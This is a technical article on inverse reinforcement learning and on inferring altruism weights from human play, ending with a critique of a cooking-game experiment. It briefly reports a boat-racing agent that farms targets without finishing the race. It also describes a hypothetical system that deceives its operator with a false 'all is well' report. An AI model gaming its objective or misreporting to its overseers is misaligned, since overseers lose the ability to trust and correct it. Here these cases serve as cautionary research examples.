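# Inferring a reward function for ethical behaviour from human choices in simulated social scenarios

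## Game scores, reward functions and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from a record of someone's behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each state or action, and IRL looks for one under which the recorded behaviour would earn the highest total over time. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Other researchers have applied IRL to how people treat one another. People, or programs standing in for them, play a game in which they can help, harm, share or follow a rule. An algorithm infers what they value from their choices, and an artificial agent then acts on the result.

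A game's points are a poor substitute for a reward function inferred from human choices. Suppose a player delivers parcels in a simulated warehouse and earns one point for each. A second player is stuck behind a fallen shelf. Each attempt to lift the shelf takes a turn in which the first player could have delivered a parcel, and the attempt sometimes fails. The score counts only parcels, so a player who spends three turns on the rescue finishes level with one who spends three turns idle. A program trained on that score by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, would gain no reward by lifting the shelf. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that such agents optimise only the features in their reward function and are indifferent to whatever the designer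 forgot to include.

An agent trained on an incomplete score can fail even at the game itself. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

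### The warehouse as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a game is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The warehouse example is small enough to write out in full.

The *states* are the situations the game can be in. Here there are two, since the second player is either stuck or free. The *actions* are deliver and lift. The *transition function* $T(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Delivering does not change the state, while lifting frees a stuck player with probability 0.8. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives a number for each turn, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a parcel delivered next turn counts nine tenths as much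 as one delivered now.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and their discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$ is the *return*. The *value* of a policy is its expected return.

Now let the reward be the score: 1 for delivering, 0 for lifting. If the game has no fixed end, a player who never lifts the shelf has a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$. A player who lifts until the other is free, and delivers from then on, has a value $V$ that satisfies

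$$V = 0.9\,(0.8 \times 10 + 0.2\,V),$$

which gives $V \approx 8.78$. Judged by the score, the rescue is a mistake.

A second reward function gives 1 for each delivery, plus an amount $w$ for every turn that begins with the other player free. This is a weighted sum of features (measured properties of the situation), which Arora and Doshi describe as a common form for rewards in IRL. Never lifting is still worth 10. The rescuer delivers in exactly those turns when the other player is free, so the rescue is now worth $8.78\,(1+w)$, which exceeds 10 once $w$ is above about 0.14. Changing the reward function has then changed which policy is best, although the game and its score are the same.

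### Score, reward, utility, preference, value and norm

Engineers often use a game's score as an agent's reward function, and people then confuse the two terms. The game's designer writes the score as part of the game, while a reward function belongs to an agent. An artificial agent's reward function is an instruction, but a human player's is a hypothesis about what would explain the player's choices.

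A *preference* is a comparison, as when the player would rather free the colleague and lose a parcel than the reverse. Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from a choice, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace IRL to this tradition in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. A *utility* is a number assigned to an outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey four axioms of rational choice, such numbers exist and the person acts as if maximising expected utility.

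Utility can attach to a whole history of play, whereas reward attaches to single turns and has to add up, which is a stricter condition. A player for whom every turn of neglect halves the worth of all that follows may have a utility function over histories but no additive reward function. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that such preferences can require a second signal, which multiplies future reward, and warns users of IRL that a reward function may represent a person badly unless the person's preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom. Under its own interpretation of what a goal is, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that a reward function that depends only on the current step can express a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies four of the five as von Neumann and Morgenstern's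 and concludes that writing a goal as a reward function rules out goals that cannot be compared or have no common measure. This matters for ethics because a player may hold, for example, that no number of parcels could outweigh a colleague's freedom, and no finite $w$ can represent that view.

These theorems don't rule out a reward function that only has to reproduce one fixed policy. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* points out, such a function always exists, because it can give +1 for the action the policy picks and −1 for any other. That function would make an agent lift the shelf, but it contains no information about why the player did so, and an inference method that returned it would have learned nothing about helping.

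*Values* are the considerations people cite as reasons, such as kindness, fairness or loyalty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons, which a table of preferences leaves out. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) adds that values have a rational structure, which lets an observer infer some of a person's values from others, and that the habit of writing values as simple utility functions has hidden this structure. Someone who frees a colleague out of concern for people in general would presumably also care about a customer who never enters the warehouse, but the weight $w$ covers only the colleague.

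A *norm* is a rule about what someone may, must or must not do. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) formalises each norm as the conditions under which an agent can or cannot take an action, and a set of norms changes the world's transitions. "Make no deliveries while a colleague is stuck" removes an action from one state, however many points that action would earn. "Whoever knocked the shelf over must lift it" is harder to express, because it depends on an earlier event that the warehouse's two states do not record.

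### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning takes an environment and a reward function and produces behaviour. In 1998 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the reverse problem, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the environment. One use he had in mind was modelling humans and animals, whose reward functions nobody can simply write down.

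Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated the problem as a Markov decision process. They named two purposes, acquiring a skill from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They characterised every reward function for which a given policy is optimal, and derived algorithms for an observer who knows the whole policy and for one who has only a finite set of trajectories. In the notation above, the observer has the states, the actions, $T$ and a set of demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions, and looks for the $R$ that best explains them.

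In the warehouse, the simplest case, an observer sees the player lift the shelf. If the player maximises expected return and the reward has the two-term form above, then $w$ is at least 0.14. If the player had ignored the shelf, $w$ would be at most 0.14. One choice therefore gives only a bound on $w$. Ng and Russell treated it as a key issue that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

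A simpler program would skip the inference and copy the actions, lifting whenever the other player is stuck. The two approaches diverge when the game changes. If a lift succeeds with probability $p$ instead of 0.8, the same algebra gives $1/(9p)$ as the weight at which a rescue becomes worthwhile. If the shelf becomes so heavy that $p$ is 0.1, this threshold rises to about 1.1. The copying program would still lift, but an agent that had inferred a weight of 0.5 would go back to its parcels. Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that a reward function transfers better than a policy because a slight change in the environment can make the policy useless but leave the reward function intact. *AI Ethics* (2017), a blog post by the researcher Daniel Kasenberg, gives two further reasons to prefer inference to mimicry. The learner may never see a demonstration of the situation it faces, and it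 may be unable to perform the demonstrator's actions, as when a wheeled robot watches a person walk.

Going back to the parcels is the right extrapolation if the human player lifted the shelf after weighing freedom against deliveries. If the player was following a rule about never abandoning a colleague, the copying program comes closer, though it doesn't represent the rule either. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), the interviewer suggests that IRL might serve as an empirical route to descriptive ethics, an account of the values people in fact hold. Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student of Russell's, describes IRL more plainly as a way of modelling behaviour with a built-in bias, the assumption that the agent is pursuing a goal, which determines how the model generalises to new environments.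 On that account, the method's advantage over copying depends on how well the assumption holds.

### From inferring rewards to learning human values

Worry about powerful AI systems prompted the step from helicopters to ethics. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) argued that nobody can write a safe goal for a very capable system by hand. His central example is Bill Hibbard's proposal to have a machine recognise signs of happiness in faces and voices and then produce as many as possible. Soares observed that the easiest way to do this is to mass-produce small animatronic dolls that trigger the recogniser. The goal does not require the smiling objects to be people, so an optimiser will sacrifice that property for a higher count. Soares explored training a system to learn the goal instead. Programmers cannot specify by hand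 what a cat looks like, but they can train a system to recognise cats, and perhaps they could train one to recognise what people value.

Soares classed IRL among the "do what I mean" approaches, in which a system models its operator, extracts the operator's preferences and acts on them. He thought existing versions were inadequate. Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. A system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend, spend what it saved on the operator and report that all is well. An operator who believes the report may prefer the second course based on what they observe, but most people would reject it if they knew the facts. People therefore have preferences about the world as well as about what they see, and a method that infers values from their reactions can confuse the two.

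*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) brought the idea to a wider audience by proposing the alignment of machines' values with human ones as a research goal and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way to pursue it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al.) later recast the problem as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. Classical IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally in isolation. In the cooperative version, the human may act less efficiently in order to teach the robot, and people playing a game while researchers watch may also do this.

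Kasenberg notes that people do not always do what is right, so a machine cannot learn moral norms from observation alone. He adds that an inferred reward function is tied to the states of the world in which the machine observed people, and it is unclear how to transfer it to a world with different states, even if the same moral principle applies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that learning rewards is unsuitable outside narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. A game with points and a stuck colleague may well be such a task, since it encourages players to weigh points against helping the colleague. An experiment could therefore succeed in the game and still give little reason to expect success elsewhere.

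### Why researchers use simulated scenarios

According to Arora and Doshi, the classical form of IRL requires fully observable states and actions, known transition probabilities and perfectly observed trajectories. These are hard to obtain outside a laboratory. In their running example of a car merging onto a motorway, recordings of real traffic exist, but researchers have to reconstruct the other driver's intentions and options. In a simulation, by contrast, the researcher wrote the transition function, and the software logs every state and action.

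The weight inferred from a choice depends on the dynamics the observer assumes. If a lift in the warehouse succeeds one time in five, and the player knows it, a rescue implies a weight of at least 0.56. An observer who believed the figure was four in five would put the minimum at 0.14 and badly underrate the player's concern. Researchers who write the simulator avoid this error because they know the true odds, but the player may still have them wrong.

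Simulation also lets researchers put many people in the same predicament, or put the same person in it many times with one detail changed, which is seldom possible in daily life. They can include choices that harm another player, and let a learning agent make mistakes, because no one is really hurt. However, people may be more callous, or more generous, when they know that nothing is at stake.

Many studies replace the human demonstrator with a program so that researchers can check the inferred reward function against the true one. Arora and Doshi describe a measure called inverse learning error, for which researchers find the best policy for the inferred reward function, then use the demonstrator's true reward function to calculate how much worse that policy does than the demonstrator's own. Researchers know the true function if they programmed the demonstrator, but nobody knows it for a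 human player. A low error with a programmed demonstrator is evidence that the algorithm can recover a reward function someone wrote in advance, under assumptions that the program was built to satisfy but that people may not satisfy at all.

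## How a reward function is computed from observed choices

An observer who sees one rescue in the warehouse learns only that $w$ is at least 0.14. Estimating $w$ requires many observed choices and an assumption about how a person's choices depend on reward. Researchers developed the main methods between 2004 and 2015, each addressing a weakness in earlier ones.

### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with the difficulty of writing a reward function for driving well, which involves trade-offs between speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. They assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $\theta$ lists their weights. The *feature expectations* of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted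 totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \;\Big|\; \pi\right].$$

The value of the policy is then $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are. An agent that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore does as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's reward function, even if that function remains unknown. If their feature expectations differ by a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent's value is at most $\varepsilon$ below the demonstrator's, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

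The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then repeatedly finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It stops when the margin falls below $\varepsilon$. A person can then pick one policy from the list, or the agent can draw one at random at the start of each game, with probabilities that make its average features match the demonstrator's.

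Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, using demonstrations from a program that followed the optimal policy. The algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than methods that copy actions. They then built a driving simulator, and one of them drove in it for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.0767 for the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first, and +0.2340 for the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible.

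Two of the other driving styles had the same collision rate. In one, the driver kept off the road and swerved back on to hit cars, and the weight on collisions was 0.1079. In the other, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the cars there, and the weight on collisions was 0.0094, compared with 0.8126 for being in the middle lane. The weights distinguished a driver who aimed at other cars from one who ignored them, which the collision rate could not do. But Abbeel and Ng's theorem guarantees nothing about the weights, so they claimed only that the weights made intuitive sense. The driver was also deliberately acting out each style, and ordinary players' motives are probably harder to infer.

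Different policies can produce the same feature totals. In the warehouse example, the two features are parcels delivered and turns with the other player free. A player who never lifts the shelf has feature expectations of (10, 0), and a player who lifts until the other is free has (8.78, 8.78). Suppose the demonstrations average (9.39, 4.39), halfway between. An agent could match them by tossing a coin at the start to decide whether to rescue the other player promptly or never. It could also match them by trying to lift the shelf with a probability of about 0.11 on each turn, which always frees the other player eventually, after eleven or twelve turns on average. Feature matching gives no reason to prefer either policy, although the trapped player might prefer one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to this ambiguity and pointed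 out that Abbeel and Ng had proposed no way to resolve it.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Feature matching also gives no measure of confidence in the weights. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the reward function as an unknown about which an observer can be more or less sure. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reward function $R$ after seeing demonstrations $D$:

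$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\, P(R).$$

The prior $P(R)$ is how plausible the observer found $R$ beforehand. The likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ is how probable the demonstrations would be if $R$ were the demonstrator's reward function. If the observer assumed that people always take the best action, a single slip would give the true reward function a likelihood of zero. Ramachandran and Amir used the *Boltzmann choice model* instead, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but never certain:

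$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random. At $\beta = 1$ an action with an expected return one unit higher is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the alternative, and at $\beta = 4$ it is 55 times as likely.

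There are too many reward functions to check one by one, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk among them. At each step it proposes a small change to the reward function and computes the best policy under the changed version. It then accepts or rejects the change according to its effect on the product of prior and likelihood. Over a long walk, the share of time spent near a reward function approximates that function's probability.

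Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, describe $\beta$ and the prior as the observer's two preconceptions about the person. With a prior centred on $w = 0$, for instance, the observer presumes that players are indifferent to one another, and this presumption affects the result most when there are few demonstrations. Using a prior lets the observer infer a range of reward functions instead of one. They suggest that an agent could act more cautiously when the range is wide, or act to draw out more information.

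The method is slow because each step of the walk requires solving the game again. PolicyWalk also estimates a separate reward for every state, and Ruiz-Serra and Harré doubt that it is feasible much beyond the 1,000 or so states on which Ramachandran and Amir tested it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampling method with much simpler steps, which scales better than PolicyWalk and works when states vary continuously.

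Ziebart and colleagues raised a different objection, that the Boltzmann model assigns probabilities to single actions and not to whole courses of action. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a first step before forking. The Boltzmann model gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and each of the forking routes 25 per cent. Similarly, suppose a player can help in two ways that begin with the same action, but can refuse in only one way. The model predicts that an indifferent player will help half the time. If the player instead chooses evenly among the three courses, they will help two-thirds of the time, and the model will wrongly infer a positive altruism weight. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the person decides. An indifferent player who first decides whether to help, and only then how, would behave as the Boltzmann model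 predicts.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart and colleagues kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the agent's features match the demonstrator's. Among all the probability distributions over paths that satisfy it, they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. Any other choice would favour some paths over others for reasons that the feature counts do not supply. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution is

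$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\zeta$ is a path through the game, $f_\zeta$ is the total of each feature along it, and $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta \cdot f}$ over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward get equal probability, so the three routes from A to B get a third each. The distribution also yields a single policy, which removes the choice between mixtures, and it allows for demonstrators who make mistakes.

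The algorithm then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable:

1. Guess the weights $\theta$, and compute the reward of every state.
2. Solve for a policy. Working backwards from the end of the game, add up $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all the paths that follow each action. The probability of an action is its share of the total for that state.
3. Run the policy forwards from the starting state to find $D_s$, the expected number of visits to each state $s$. Multiply by the features of each state to get the expected feature counts.
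4. Subtract these from the demonstrator's average feature counts, $\tilde f$.
5. Add a small multiple of the difference to $\theta$ and return to step 2. Stop when the difference is close to zero.

Step 5 works because the difference in counts is the gradient of the log-likelihood, that is, the direction in which a change of weights most quickly makes the demonstrations more probable. The log-probability of one demonstrated path is $\theta \cdot f_\zeta - \log Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ with respect to the weights is $f_\zeta$. The derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$ is the average of $f$ over all paths, each weighted by its probability under the current weights, which is the expected feature count. Averaging over the demonstrations gives

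$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_s D_s\, \phi(s).$$

Raising the weight on a feature makes a demonstrated path more probable to the extent that the path contains that feature. It also favours every other path that contains the feature, which lowers the demonstrated path's probability because probabilities add up to one. The gradient is the net effect. If the demonstrator helps more often than the current policy does, the weight on helping goes up. When the gradient reaches zero, the policy's feature counts match the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies here too. In games without chance, the likelihood has a single peak, so the initial guess does not affect the answer.

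For games with chance, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiplied the probability of each path by its transition probabilities and assumed that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. That assumption is doubtful in a game where a shelf may not move when someone lifts it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the 2008 method includes the environment's randomness in the entropy, which biases the model towards risk-taking. Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 with *maximum causal entropy*, which includes only the randomness in the person's own choices.

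The 2008 experiment used human demonstrators on real roads, not in a simulation. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, and modelled the road network with more than 300,000 states and 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The predicted routes shared 78.79 per cent of their distance with the real ones, compared with 77.74 per cent for weights fitted with the Boltzmann action model and 72.38 per cent for predicting the fastest route. Rawat and Rust mistakenly describe the 78.79 per cent result as nearly 80 per cent of paths predicted correctly. The improvement over the Boltzmann model was statistically significant but small, and accurate predictions don't show that the drivers weighed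 the features this way.

### Rewards computed by a neural network

All of these methods except PolicyWalk, which uses no features, compute the reward as a weighted sum of features chosen by the researcher. Sharing food may matter much more when the other player has none than when they have plenty. A weighted sum can express this difference only if the researcher includes "shared while the other had none" as a separate feature.

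Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network in 2015. As Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe it, the network takes in a description of the state, which can be as raw as an image, and puts out a reward. The algorithm trains it by the maximum-entropy principle. The loop is the same except for the last step, where the difference in visits passes back through the network:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_s \left(\tilde D_s - D_s\right) \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s).$$

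Here $\tilde D_s$ is the demonstrator's average number of visits to state $s$, $r_\theta(s)$ is the network's output, and $\theta$ now stands for the network's parameters. If the demonstrator visits a state more often than the current policy does, training raises the reward of that state and of others that the network treats as similar. When the reward is a weighted sum, $\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s)$ is $\phi(s)$, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

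The amount of computation does not grow with the number of demonstrations, according to Ruiz-Serra and Harré, but the algorithm still has to solve for a policy in every round. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues later used the general approach to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips by Google Maps users. The resulting route recommendations were 16 to 24 per cent better on the team's measure of quality.

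A neural network has no single number that can be identified as the altruism weight, which is a drawback for studying ethical behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a partial remedy by Liang and colleagues, who trained a simple choice model with readable weights to imitate the policy that a neural-network method had learned. Those weights describe the simple model, which may miss the patterns that made a network necessary.

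### An illustration with onions

The smallest possible social choice shows what these methods can extract from data. What follows is an illustration and not the analysis of any study. A player has an onion and can keep it, which is worth 1, or give it to another player, which is worth $w$. The round then ends, so the return from each action is just its reward, and the Boltzmann model gives

$$P(\text{share}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(1-w)}}.$$

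In an experiment on learning altruism from people playing a cooking game, 476 of the 2,958 recorded traces (16.1 per cent) showed sharing. If we treat each trace as one such choice, the formula gives $\beta(1-w) = 1.65$.

With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the maximum-entropy loop finds the weight in a few rounds. A first guess of $w = 0$ predicts sharing with probability 0.269. The observed rate is 0.108 lower, so the weight has to fall. If each adjustment is five times the difference, the weight moves to −0.54, then −0.62, and settles at −0.65. A negative altruism weight means spite, since this player would give something up to stop the other player from having an onion.

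A different $\beta$ leads to a different conclusion about the same players:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Inferred $w$ | Reading | Predicted sharing if sharing is worth $2w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.65 | Spite | 9% |
| 2 | 0.17 | Slight concern | 21% |
| 4 | 0.59 | Considerable concern | 67% |

If the players choose carelessly, they would share more than 16 per cent of the time by accident even if they were indifferent to the other player. If they choose carefully, they would share 16 per cent of the time only if they cared a good deal about the other player. If the 2,958 traces are independent, they already determine the product $\beta(1-w)$ to within about 0.1. More rounds of the same kind would narrow that margin but would not separate $\beta$ from $w$.

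Varying the situation does help. If the other player needs the onion twice as much in some rounds, sharing is worth $2w$ in those rounds. The last column of the table shows what each reading predicts for them, and the predictions differ enough that a modest experiment could show which is right. Sharing in the new rounds depends on $\beta(1-2w) = 2\beta(1-w) - \beta = 3.30 - \beta$, so we can calculate $\beta$ from the observed sharing rate and then find $w$.

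This works only if players are equally careful in both kinds of round and value the onion as the analyst assumes. A player who gave away about one onion in six, regardless of the other player's need, would share 16 per cent of the time in both kinds of round. The equations would then give $\beta = 1.65$ and $w = 0$, so a consistent giver would look like a player who is indifferent to the other and shares only by mistake.

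The assumed value of $\beta$ also affects how an agent that maximises the inferred reward would act. In the ordinary rounds, all three weights are below 1, so the agent keeps every onion, although the people it learned from gave some away. In the rounds where sharing counts double, the agent always shares if the analyst assumed $\beta = 4$ and never shares if the analyst assumed 1 or 2.

### The same model in economics

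Economists arrived at the same formula separately through *dynamic discrete choice*, a branch of econometrics that infers people's preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust trace the field to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, which Rust extended to sequences in 1987. In these models, a person choosing action $a$ receives a reward with two parts, $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. The person knows both parts, but the economist cannot observe $\varepsilon(a)$, which varies from one occasion to the next. If $\varepsilon$ follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with scale $\sigma$, the probability of each action takes the Boltzmann form with $\beta = 1/\sigma$. Rawat and Rust call the 2010 version of maximum-entropy IRL "nearly isomorphic" to these models. As in maximum-entropy IRL, Rust's nested fixed point algorithm searches over reward parameters in an outer loop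 and solves the decision problem in an inner one.

The two fields explain the randomness differently. In Ramachandran and Amir's method, as Rawat and Rust read it, a person who takes the worse action has made a mistake. In the economic model, the person always takes the best action, for reasons that the economist sometimes cannot see. Under the first explanation, the 476 acts of sharing onions were mistakes by people who generally preferred to keep their food. Under the second, the person had a good reason to share each time. An agent meant to behave well should ignore the mistakes but needs to learn the reasons. Sharing rates in identical rounds cannot distinguish between the two, so telling them apart requires further assumptions or other kinds of evidence.

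Economists mostly estimate reward functions to predict behaviour under conditions that do not yet exist. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has changed the tax too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. Such forecasts depend on the model's assumptions, but researchers can sometimes check the forecasts against real behaviour. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change. An onion experiment could use the same design by fitting a model to the ordinary rounds and testing it on those where sharing counts double.

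### What the analyst supplies before any data arrive

With any method, the inferred reward function depends on several choices the analyst makes in advance, including how to describe the situation. Ruiz-Serra and Harré stress that the features in this description are the observer's and may not be what the person responds to. They give the example of an observer who infers a blind pedestrian's goals from visual features, which the pedestrian is not using. In a cooking game, an analyst who records only who has an onion cannot discover that a player was returning a favour.

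The analyst also supplies the transition probabilities, but the player may be wrong about them, even in a simulation. Some newer methods use recorded transitions instead of an explicit model of the environment, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume the person's beliefs are accurate. An analyst who knows the reward can infer beliefs from choices. For example, Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that the players want to win the game. To infer the reward and the beliefs together, an analyst needs further assumptions, or observations from more than one kind of task.

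Analysts often assume a value for the discount factor. In the warehouse, a rescue implies a weight of at least $(1-\gamma)/(0.8\,\gamma)$, which is 0.14 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1.25 with $\gamma = 0.5$. An analyst who assumes the lower discount factor will therefore infer a minimum weight about nine times as large from the same rescue, because a more impatient player must care more about the colleague's later freedom to accept losing parcels now.

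The last input is the choice model, including $\beta$. An analyst could estimate $\beta$ from solitary rounds, where players can gain only points, and use the same value for the social rounds. That would be enough to complete the onion calculation if people chose as carefully with another player's onion as with their own points, but they may take more or less care over a choice that affects someone else.

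## The cooking-game experiment on learning altruism

The onion counts in the earlier illustration came from real players. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, recorded 300 American adults playing a cooking game, inferred reward functions from their moves and gave those functions to artificial agents. They wanted to know whether an agent could learn a group's typical level of altruism by observation and then act on it in a new situation. They defined altruism as benefiting someone else to one's own detriment.

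The idea for the experiment came from developmental psychology. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025) describes earlier work in which two of the researchers, Andrew Meltzoff and Rodolfo Cortes Barragan, saw signs of altruism in children as young as 19 months. They also found more sharing among children raised in Latino American culture. Meltzoff wondered whether a machine could learn values by watching people, as a child does. The team predicted that Latino adults would share more than White adults, citing research that describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivist.

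### The game and the players

The game was a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs work in separate kitchens. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, collects the cooked soup in a bowl and delivers it, which adds 10 points to that chef's own score. The chef on the right has to walk much further for onions than the chef on the left. The chef on the left can leave an onion for the other on a square between the kitchens, called the cooperation bridge. The onion store never runs out, but giving an onion away takes time that the chef could have spent making soup.

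Each person played three 60-second rounds, on the left in Rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in Round 2. The other chef was always a bot, but the researchers did not tell the players this. In Rounds 1 and 3, the bot signalled for help with an exclamation mark on the screen whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed. In Round 2, a random half of the players met a bot that left onions on the bridge for them, and the rest met one that never shared.

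Of the 300 players, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers recruited them through three online platforms between November 2021 and September 2022. Players from the main platform, Prolific, received two dollars for about ten minutes. The stated goal was to cook as many soups as possible, and both scores and the clock stayed on the screen.

Pay did not depend on soups, so giving onions away lowered a player's score but not their earnings. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this may have widened the difference between the groups, and that the difference might change if soups earned cash. A player who kept every onion was pursuing the game's stated goal, and may have been following instructions or concentrating too hard to notice the exclamation marks, rather than being indifferent. The researchers also did not examine what players believed about the other chef, and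 anyone who suspected it was a bot had little moral reason to help it.

### What the players did

In Round 1, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. If the groups did not differ, a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand experiments. The researchers based the sample size on the effect they saw in an initial 100 participants. If those 100 are among the 300, the final test is somewhat less independent than the one-in-a-thousand figure implies.

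The gap between the two groups is small compared with the differences among individuals within them. The standard deviations were 0.28 for Latino players and 0.21 for White players, larger than the averages. The published test statistic implies that group membership accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variance in sharing. Joseph's description of altruism as "far more pronounced" among the Latino players is therefore too strong. An agent tuned to either group's average would misjudge many of that group's members.

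The group difference was statistically significant in Round 1 but not in Round 3, the only other round that measured giving, because players received onions in Round 2. The lack of a significant difference in Round 3 does not prove that the groups had converged, because half the players had just met a generous bot and half a selfish one, which added variation.

Gender also complicates the comparison. Women made up 77.9 per cent of the White players but only 51.8 per cent of the Latino players, and men shared more than women in Round 1. In their supplement, Oliveira and colleagues describe the gender difference both as about 10 per cent and as double the group difference, which is hard to reconcile. If men shared 0.10 more onions per soup than women, the gender mix would account for about 0.03 of the 0.10 gap between the groups. If men shared 0.20 more, it would account for about 0.05. The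 researchers report that Latino players were still significantly more collaborative after they controlled for age, gender and political orientation. But they sorted the training data by group without balancing it for gender, so the agents learned from the uncorrected gap.

The sharing figures also fit poorly with the training data from the same round, in which players put 2,482 onions in their own pots, enough for at most 827 soups, and 476 on the bridge. That is at least 0.57 shared onions per soup, more than twice the average for either group. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy, but an average taken over players can differ from a ratio of totals, and generous players who delivered no soup may have been left out of the average. Another weakness of the measure is that a clumsy player who delivers few soups gets a higher figure than a skilful one who gives away the same number of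 onions.

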